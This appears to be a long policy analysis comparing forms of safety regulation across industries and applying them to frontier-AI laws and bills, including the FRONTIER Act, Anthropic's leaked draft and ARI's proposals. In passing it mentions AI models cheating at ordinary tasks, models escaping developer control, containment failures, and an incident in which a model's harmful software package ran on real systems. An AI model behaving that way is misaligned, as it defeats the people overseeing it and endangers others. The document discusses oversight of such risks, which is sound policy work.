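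The power grid shows why it is important to be able to enforce standards. After a power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the electricity industry responded with voluntary reliability standards, which some companies did not fully follow. Congress made the standards mandatory in 2005, after an even larger blackout in 2003.

The grid's standards are still detailed, and FERC, the federal energy regulator, keeps revising them. In March 2026 it approved stronger protections for computer systems that it classes as low-impact (FERC, 2026). In September it approved a new physical-security standard with ten requirements, including a 1,500-foot proximity rule, and a deadline of October 2028, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026). So prescriptive rules can be kept current, but revising them and bringing the changes into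 force takes years.

Flexibility suited chemical plants better because the sites varied so much. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, where locks and access controls on the building would work better. The 18 outcomes could suit both the campus and a large factory. This flexibility caused neither weakness in the table, since officials can neglect any kind of law and Congress can let it expire.

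After setting detailed fire rules, the US nuclear regulator took 24 years to offer the kind of flexibility that TSA introduced for pipelines in one. The rules followed a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around the cables. The regulator issued the rules in 1980 and required plants to keep duplicate sets of safety cables apart, for example with a three-hour fire barrier or with 20 feet of clear space plus detectors and sprinklers. Many older plants were laid out differently, so the regulator granted hundreds of exemptions. In 2004 it began letting plants instead analyse their own fire risks and show that they met performance goals. The original rules remained available, but the operators of nearly half the country's reactors chose to switch.

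Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to rank the two forms by the security they achieve. They also warn that some features of these regimes may reflect political bargains. Their choice of cases could also affect the lessons. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have mostly picked case studies for AI regulation by intuition. Their paper instead scores US federal agencies on features such as technical expertise, fines against powerful companies and attention to uncertain risks. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with nearly twice the score of the second-placed Federal Reserve. The scores were meant to identify cases worth studying and do not show which agencies' rules worked.

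### Leaky homes, rigged engines and a bank run

In 1991 New Zealand replaced detailed local building rules with a national performance-based code. The code required walls to keep out water that could damage the building, but let builders choose how. Many built houses with flat, plaster-like cladding, little or no roof overhang, and no gap behind the cladding for water to drain through. By the late 1990s they could also use untreated timber for the frame, which rotted when water got in. Builders could have the work approved by the local council or by a private certifier they chose and paid.

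The rot took years to appear. In 2009 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that the total cost would be NZ$11.3 billion. The political scientist Peter May argued in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) that the main failure was a lack of accountability, because the code had given builders more freedom without ensuring that anyone would answer for the results.

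The government kept the performance-based code, but from 2004 it introduced licensing for builders, required treated timber in more places and published much more detailed designs that officials would accept as compliant. Private certifiers disappeared. Builders who wanted certainty could follow the published designs, which worked almost like prescriptive rules, while the rest had to prove that their own designs worked.

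The outcome-based code was not solely to blame. Vancouver had a similar crisis with apartment buildings in the 1980s and 1990s, when Canadian building codes were considerably more prescriptive. Both places adopted new designs and materials faster than anyone learned how they held up in rain, and the damage stayed hidden inside the walls.

Volkswagen's fraud was different because the required outcome was precise and regulators did test for it. American law limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit, and carmakers had to prove compliance in laboratory tests. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The company eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

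Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by testing three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, generally complied. Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical excuses. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

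In *The Law of the Test* (2017), Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash describe how manufacturers of truck engines had already used software to get around emissions tests in the 1990s. Seven of them agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion in 1998, but regulators kept relying mainly on laboratory tests for cars. The European Union has since added road tests. A numerical limit was still a sensible way to control pollution, since a rule prescribing particular equipment would not have stopped Volkswagen from turning that equipment down after the test.

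British finance is the usual example of regulation by principles going wrong. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated banks partly through thousands of pages of detailed rules and partly through 11 broad principles, one of which required firms to maintain adequate financial resources. In April 2007 it published a plan to rely more on principles and outcomes. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, had financed its rapid growth largely by borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze, it could not replace that funding, and in September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their money.

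In June 2007 the FSA allowed Northern Rock to use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed. The models produced a lower figure, and the bank announced a larger dividend weeks before the crisis. Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in *The run on the Rock* (2008) that the FSA had failed in its duty as a regulator. The FSA admitted in an internal review that it had assigned too few staff to the bank and that they had changed too often. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles".

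Sants's remark overemphasizes bad character. Northern Rock's managers seem to have believed in their strategy, and a supervisor willing to challenge it could have used the principle on adequate resources. American banks operated under more detailed rules and failed in large numbers during the same crisis. But the principles did make it easier for the FSA to do nothing, because there was no specific limit on market borrowing for the bank to break.

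### An outcome that regulators could measure

American regulators had more success with sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, and tried both kinds of rule. A 1977 law effectively required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, machines that remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. A 1990 law instead limited the industry's total emissions and gave each plant allowances that it could use or sell. Plants could install scrubbers, switch to cleaner coal or buy allowances from a plant that had cut its emissions more cheaply.

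*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2013) reports that power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million tons to 10.2 million, even though electricity generation from coal rose by 25 percent. The law was not the only cause, because railway deregulation had made it cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal across the country. But few other outcome-based rules have such a clear record.

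The rule had unusual advantages. Instruments in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and a plant that emitted more than its allowances covered owed an automatic penalty of $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation. Regulators cared mostly about total emissions, so a bad month at one plant mattered little if others did better. A limit on how often AI models cheat at ordinary tasks could share some of these features, but a rule against losing model weights could not, because a single theft is enough to cause the harm.

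### What planning achieves

The best statistical evidence is for management-based rules, although it comes from pollution and workplace injuries. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied laws in 14 American states that required factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals. Most of these laws did not require factories to carry out their plans. Bennear tracked just over 31,000 factories and found that toxic releases in states with these laws fell by nearly 30 percent relative to those in other states, but the effect faded after about six years.

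One plausible explanation is that planning makes managers notice cheap improvements, which eventually run out. If so, a law that requires only a plan would do most of its good early, and a regulator would then need to require more. The estimate is also weakened by its data, because factories reported their own releases and a pound of a mildly toxic chemical counts the same as a pound of a very dangerous one. States that passed these laws may also have differed from the others in ways that affected pollution.

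Factories had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount, so a factory that dropped just below the threshold appeared to have eliminated its releases. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) found that this effect could account for as much as 40 percent of the reported decline in releases in Massachusetts. An AI law that requires reports only above a threshold could overstate progress in the same way.

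A California rule provides evidence on what inspectors should look for. Since 1991 the state has required employers to write and follow an injury-prevention programme. John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND compared injury rates before and after inspections in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012). Where inspectors penalised an employer for failing to train workers, fix hazards or investigate injuries, the injury rate fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years. Inspectors imposed these penalties in only about 5 percent of inspections. In another 20 percent, they penalised the employer only for lacking a proper written programme, and injuries did not noticeably fall.

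Employers may attract a closer inspection after an unusually bad year and then improve anyway, so the 20 percent figure may be too high. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, avoided that problem by comparing 409 workplaces that California had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The inspectors enforced many specific safety rules as well as the planning duty, so this is evidence for inspection in general.

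All these results concern harms that happen often enough to be counted. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by a US National Academies committee, examined industries where the worst accidents are rare, including pipelines and offshore oil. It found no good statistical basis for saying which type of rule prevents catastrophes, and it gave no effect sizes.

The committee also thought the usual labels were confusing because they don't separate whether a rule applies to means or ends from how broad it is. It proposed four types of rule instead.

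| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow ("micro")** | Install a particular valve | Keep a measured leak below a set limit |
| **Broad ("macro")** | Run a system for finding and managing risks | Avoid causing harm, or pay for it |

A narrow rule about ends can leave a firm very little freedom if only one technology meets the limit, while management-based regulation, which is a broad rule about means, can leave it a great deal. The committee concluded that none of the four types of rule is best everywhere, and that the choice depends on the hazard, how capable and varied the firms are, and whether the regulator has the staff to enforce the rule. It warned that management-based rules need inspectors who can judge the quality of a company's analysis.

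### Where each form worked, and how AI differs

Prescriptive rules fitted best where firms were alike, as payment-card businesses are in the data they handle. They fitted badly where equipment varied, as in pipelines and older reactors, and regulators had to consider hundreds of exceptions. Outcome-based rules worked well when someone could measure the result continuously and under real conditions. Written plans helped when inspectors also checked what employers did. Frontier AI developers are fairly similar, which favours prescriptive rules for basic security, but there are three reasons to be careful about applying these lessons to them.

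**AI security rules have to work against attackers who adapt.** If a laboratory closes three of the ten ways to steal its weights, a capable thief may use one of the other seven, whereas a factory that fixes 30 percent of its leaks will usually release less pollution. We therefore can't use the effect sizes from pollution and workplace safety to estimate how much a similar rule would reduce theft. The pipeline and payment-card regimes are better comparisons because they also deal with intelligent attackers, but far less has been published about their results.

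**AI changes quickly.** New Zealand's homes rotted for years before anyone understood the scale of the problem. In AI, models can go from failing every attempt to break into a hardened network to succeeding every time within a year. TSA's temporary directives suit that pace better than a permanent rule because the agency had to reconsider them every year. Its proposed permanent rule was still unfinished after 19 months. But TSA used emergency powers to write its first measures without public comment, and it then had to deal with hundreds of requests for exceptions.

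**There are few frontier developers, which makes supervision much easier.** If five developers asked for alternatives at the same rate as pipeline operators, the regulator would receive about 20 requests and could examine each one properly. It also wouldn't need to rely on self-assessment, as the health department had to when it oversaw more than a million organisations.

But a small number of firms makes it harder to learn whether a rule works. Bennear could detect a 30 percent change because she had data on 31,000 factories. Nobody could do the same with five laboratories, especially if the law covered them all from the same day. A regulator would have to learn from more frequent events, such as attempted intrusions, simulated attacks and near misses, and would need to start recording them before the rule took effect for comparison. Regulators can be slow to measure their results. In 2022,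 for example, GAO found that TSA had no measures of whether its work to protect internet-connected devices was effective, and two years later TSA still had not carried out GAO's recommendation to develop them.

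## Which mix do AI laws and bills use?

The AI laws passed so far are mainly management-based. A frontier developer must write a safety framework, follow it and usually publish it. Prescriptive rules cover details that are easy to check, such as how soon a firm must report an incident. Only the EU also requires the safeguards to be adequate. The American federal proposals differ on whether to add such a requirement, who would judge whether a firm had met it and what the government could do if the firm had not.

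### What the existing laws require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315.

| Law | Prescriptive duties | Management-based duties | Duty to achieve an adequate result |
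|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Write a safety framework, follow it and reassess it at least once a year | Keep systemic risks acceptable; provide adequate cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; publish a report with each new model | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; review it every year | None |
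| New York's RAISE Act | Report incidents within 72 hours | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | None |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes a federal law, describes the three state laws as having common requirements, so SB 315 belongs with the other two. ARI objects that such state laws do not guarantee an adequate framework.

Suppose one developer promises to test each new model for a week and does so, while another promises a month but stops after three weeks. Only the second has broken California's law, even though it tested three times as long. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise as little as it reasonably can.

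Publication has the opposite effect, because customers, journalists and job applicants can compare what companies promise. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but such pressure is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce. It would do little for safeguards that applicants never hear about.

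The EU's rules go further. The AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. Under the Code, a developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead only with models that meet them. The Commission can then challenge the result, whereas a Californian prosecutor cannot if the company has kept its promises.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million for each violation. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August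 2027 to comply. After only four months of enforcement, developers have little evidence of how strictly the Commission will interpret "adequate".

### The federal proposals

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and its sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

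The House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft among lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. The other proposals in the table are policy papers. Mitch and colleagues offer their regime as an example for lawmakers to adapt.

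| Proposal | Main duties | Who checks | Who could stop a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements; the largest firms also face an adequacy check | Auditors check compliance; licensed verifiers check adequacy | The commerce secretary, for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days | House bill, not yet law |
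| Anthropic's draft | Undergo outside evaluation; follow security protocols | Evaluators that register themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Leaked draft; Anthropic has promised changes |
| ARI | Follow a framework that meets federal standards, which may not fall | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Policy paper |
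| OpenAI | Follow a published framework; have the most capable models evaluated before release | A federal testing centre and outside assessors | Nobody, on the strength of the evaluation | Policy paper |
| Mitch and colleagues | Install prescribed controls; the riskiest developers must also achieve set outcomes | Government inspectors and testers | The regulator, if a firm fails to correct faults | Research report |
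| Amodei | Assess risks; wait before using a new model to improve the next | Outside testers, and evaluators working inside firms | The government, if training is too risky | Outline in an essay |

All six would have outsiders check the developers. They differ most over whether anyone should check that the safeguards are good enough and how much power officials should have.

### From compliance to adequacy

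The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers by training compute, revenue and spending, and each tier carries the duties of those below it. Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model and tell the government about any critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. A large developer would also write and follow a framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year.

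The auditor checks the firm's compliance by comparing what it did with what it promised in its framework. This is much like a financial audit, in which the accountant checks that the books are accurate but does not judge whether the business is a good one. Neither the auditor nor the firm may have a financial interest in the other, and the firm may not tie payment to the findings.

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would have to review them every year. Those requirements should stop a developer from passing its audit with an empty framework. But the drafting needs work. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* says that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but the clause that obliges a developer to write a framework does not mention them. The fines are for breaking the section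 that contains that clause, so a company could argue that it had complied with the clause and did not have to meet the minimum requirements.

The largest developers would also undergo an adequacy check by a licensed verifier at least every six months. The verifier would see unredacted records and examine the models a developer uses only internally as well as those it sells. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time.

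These checks would start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the rules took the full 180 days and the first suitable licence was issued immediately afterwards, the deadline for hiring a verifier would fall about 18 months after the bill became law.

### What a verifier would have to decide

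The verifier has to judge whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The contribution must take one of several listed forms, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

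Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $5 billion of benefits a year and thinks a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. The expected loss equals the benefits when the chance is 1 in 200. Catastrophes are too rare for a record without one to show whether the model's risk was above or below that level, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

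The definition also compares total benefits with total risk, which can let a firm skip a safeguard that is obviously worth having. In the example, a $50 million safeguard that halved the 1 in 1,000 risk would prevent an expected loss of $500 million a year, but the model passes without it. The definition also permits more risk from a more useful model. If the benefits were $50 billion a year, the model would pass with any risk below 1 in 20.

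The bill does not specify whose benefits count or what the verifier should compare the model with. If a rival already sells a model nearly as good, a new one might earn its developer billions while adding little for the public. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have trials that measure both in large numbers of patients. The under secretary could answer some of these questions in the minimum requirements for assessments, and could require a developer to adopt any safeguard whose benefit clearly exceeds its cost.

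If a verifier finds weaknesses, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether that response is adequate. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that skipped these steps could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. But the adequacy check is less of an outcome-based duty than it looks, because the bill's list of punishable violations does not include having inadequate safeguards. The under secretary is supposed to write rules on when corrections become mandatory. Until then, a developer could reject the recommendations and face little more than bad publicity, unless the danger was imminent.

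The verifier, by contrast, risks its licence, which the under secretary must revoke if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier can keep the licence only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the safeguards were inadequate because the developer didn't make that correction. This gives the verifier a reason to write candid reports even when the client is paying. It might also lead a verifier to list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

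Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could not sue the verifier for carelessness. They could sue only over deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might agree to verify a frontier model, since one disaster could bankrupt them. ARI accepts limited protection while the government examines the same risks itself, but would reduce that protection once the public relies mainly on private verifiers, because immunity would then protect negligent work when nobody else was checking the risks.

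### Who should judge adequacy?

ARI would always leave the adequacy check to government examiners, who would compare each framework with published federal standards covering weapons, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Their task would be easier than a verifier's under the FRONTIER Act, because they would have written standards to apply. The officials who write those standards would make the hard judgement once, for all firms.

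Private verifiers could help check compliance if a market for them developed. At first, the government and one verifier chosen by the developer would examine the same risks. Later, two verifiers could do most of the examinations, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. If two reports differed markedly, that would prompt a review, which should make it harder for a developer to benefit from choosing a lenient verifier. The government would still do some examinations in every area so that its staff kept their skills.

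ARI's plan depends on the government being able to hire and keep these examiners. OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models before release, and the centre could recommend safeguards but not block a model. If the centre missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from being delayed by an inactive agency, but Congress could also make the evaluation meaningless by underfunding the centre. Under the proposal, the evaluation requirement would begin only once the centre had enough expertise, and developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they responded.

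OpenAI's plan would also require developers to explain why any remaining risks were "appropriately managed", but it would let them decide whether to release a model. Pressure to manage those risks adequately would have to come from publicity, audits and liability for severe harm.

### RAND's hybrid

Mitch and colleagues propose the mix closest to what the record of other industries supports. Their mandatory regime would require a baseline of prescribed controls at every covered laboratory. Developers of the riskiest models would also have to achieve outcomes, such as preventing a sophisticated state from stealing or tampering with the weights. Each of these developers would write a plan for doing so, and a federal regulator would judge whether the plan was good enough.

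Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare the plans with actual practice. Government hackers from the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could attack the laboratory's systems to test the defences. A firm that failed would receive a list of corrections, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days for a moderate one. If it did not comply, the regulator could fine it, suspend some of its operations or publicise the failure.

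The baseline may be too demanding for smaller developers. Mitch and colleagues suggest it could broadly match level 3 on RAND's security scale, which some frontier laboratories had probably not reached in 2025. Extending it to developers of low-risk models, as the illustration does, would be expensive for them and would protect weights few thieves would want. The controls would make more sense as a baseline for frontier developers alone.

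The study also describes three weaker arrangements. One would require security only from companies that sell AI to the federal government. In another, an industry consortium would certify its members. The last would rely on voluntary cooperation, with the government sharing intelligence and helping firms to vet staff and test their defences. Mitch and colleagues rate the mandatory regime highest for security and likely compliance, but they also consider it the heaviest burden on industry. They rate voluntary cooperation lowest for security but consider it a light burden. These ratings reflect the researchers' judgement rather than measured results.

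Procurement rules could still be useful while Congress debates a law, because the White House could introduce them without new legislation. But they would not affect a lab that did not want government contracts, and a government that badly wanted a particular model might lower its requirements to get it.

### Stopping a dangerous model

Most of these checks take weeks or months, so several proposals add a faster power for emergencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip both if the danger was too urgent.

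This provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. To continue the suspension, the secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

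Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except to hear a constitutional challenge. A company might therefore lose its main product for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. If the secretary let the order lapse, no court could rule on whether the evidence had justified it. The secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, which would limit the damage but not compensate the company.

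Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. A court reviewing a final order under the FRONTIER Act would instead ask whether the secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, so it could uphold a reasonable decision that it would not have made itself.

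ARI proposes a compromise in which an emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the review took too long. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

ARI's version handles the trade-off best. In one of the 2026 incidents, an Anthropic model's harmful software package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, so requiring the government to win in court before acting could easily take too long. But letting an official act for 45 days without a judge allows far more time than an emergency requires. Under ARI's plan, the government could still act immediately, but it would have to start justifying its action within three days. Judges would need technical advisers independent of both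 sides, because few judges could assess a model's abilities on their own.

### The argument over Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

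The evaluators could certify themselves and did not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act's licences do not remove that incentive, but they let the government punish a verifier that acts on it.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, criticized the court procedure. Hashim reports that the draft requires a judge to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would surely consider that harm anyway, since it would be the government's reason for bringing the case, but a company's lawyers could use the omission to argue that the list is complete.

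The objection with the longest-lasting consequences is that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. If the tests became obsolete, only Congress could replace them. The draft would also override some state laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, argued that a law that displaces state safety rules should at least create federal ones that can evolve. This seems right, since TSA needed only a year to discover that its first pipeline rules did not fit, and AI changes faster than pipelines do.

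Hashim found that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including in its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Those provisions address dangers that became much more obvious after Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July, and Congress could add the provisions to that bill.

Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put ideas Anthropic had advocated for months into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices. He said it left out some things the company would like to see in law. He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

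This did not satisfy Mowshowitz, who argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it wants, and that they will treat the text as a starting point for compromise. Negotiations usually work that way. A weak opening offer from the company best known for supporting regulation gives other companies little reason to offer more.

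Amodei's outline, published six weeks after the leak, is stronger. It would put evaluators inside companies, let the government block risky training, and set a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. Cimino had said that Anthropic was still working out how to turn some of these newer ideas into law.

The speed limit is the most prescriptive item in any of the federal proposals. A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has begun with 14 days for its own models, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). An inspector could easily check the date, but the law would need to define how much better a model must be before the wait applies. The wait's usefulness also depends on the tests that people run during it. A developer could comply by doing nothing for 60 days and learn nothing about the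 model, so the law should say what the developer must find out before the period ends and what happens if the answer is bad.

### What happens to state laws?

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want national rules rather than a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the bill aims to displace. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI.

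A single set of rules would save companies from reporting the same incident to several governments on different deadlines. But the bill's clause displacing state law has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and the government would have 180 days to set up its system for incident reports. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its framework duties months before the federal ones began. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement applies.

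The clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do. It applies to every company that builds an AI model, including those too small to count as frontier developers. States could not require incident reports from these smaller companies, and the federal government would not require them either.

ARI would let a company satisfy a state requirement by meeting a federal one that covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. States could still add stricter rules. This would reduce duplicate paperwork and let states respond to new dangers, but developers would not have the certainty of a single national standard. OpenAI, like the bill's sponsors, wants federal law to override state rules on the same risks.

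### Restrictions without published criteria

The US government has already restricted frontier models without any of these laws. In June 2026, it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both models. OpenAI made significant changes to a version of its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies said the demands were excessive for the safety problems officials identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*.

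The companies lost money or time, so their complaints are not impartial. Officials also had cause for concern, since the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed business leaders as well as the government. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the restrictions were excessive, and a restricted company cannot know what to change before its next release. ARI describes such interventions as regular. The two named cases do not prove that, but they show that unexplained decisions are a real danger.

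They also show why governments value discretion. Officials acted within weeks, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days just to write its first regulations. A prescriptive list of safeguards would not have settled the matter either, because officials were worried about what the models could do. If the government had stated its limits on dangerous abilities, given written reasons and offered a quick appeal, it would have helped both companies and kept its power to act.

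The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act would require each order to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction, and it would allow an appeal. The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of what happened in June, because an official who imposed export controls and cited competition with China could argue that the restriction had a different ground.

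Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft in response to the June restrictions, to protect itself from a capricious government. If so, the draft restricts the government more than necessary. Barring the government from acting without a court order does protect a developer from an official with a grudge, but ARI's 72-hour limit would too, and it would still let the government respond to a real emergency.

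### A FINRA for AI

In July the Trump administration was considering a more permanent arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent body that would vet AI models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, much as FINRA does for stockbrokers. Claims Journal reported that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and that, according to one person familiar with it, President Trump had not yet seen it. An administration official said only that it was considering several proposals.

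The plan resembled a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body with a board of independent technical experts. AI companies would pay for the body and the federal government would oversee it. Government laboratories would help it develop tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea. David Sacks was less keen on government approval of models in general. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model that month, he said America was "tying itself in knots".

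A single body would have a clear advantage over the competing verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, because a developer could not leave it for a more lenient rival. But the administration's plan would give the AI industry a larger part in setting the standards, which ARI's plan is meant to prevent by keeping private verifiers out of rulemaking. Banks, which would also have a say, are likely targets of AI-assisted hacking, so they might resist standards that suited only the developers, though they would have less reason to care about biological weapons.

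The Securities and Exchange Commission's staff know stockbroking well but know much less about frontier AI, so the commission would struggle to tell whether an industry-funded body had set its standards too low. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would supervise the body better if Congress gave it the staff and legal authority. The July reports also left open which assessments the new body would carry out, and the plan would do little to address the companies' complaints until somebody decided that.

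## Which measurable thresholds could decide which firms are covered?

The law must make clear which developers it covers, whether a government examiner, a licensed verifier or an industry body checks them. Most laws and proposals use a measurable threshold, usually training compute, spending on AI development or revenue. Lawmakers could also use the number of people who depend on a firm or the abilities its models show in tests.

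Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The legal thresholds are 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros).

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Money | Period for the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | None | None |
| California's SB 53, "large" developers | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year |
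| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Over 10²⁶ | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Previous 36 months |
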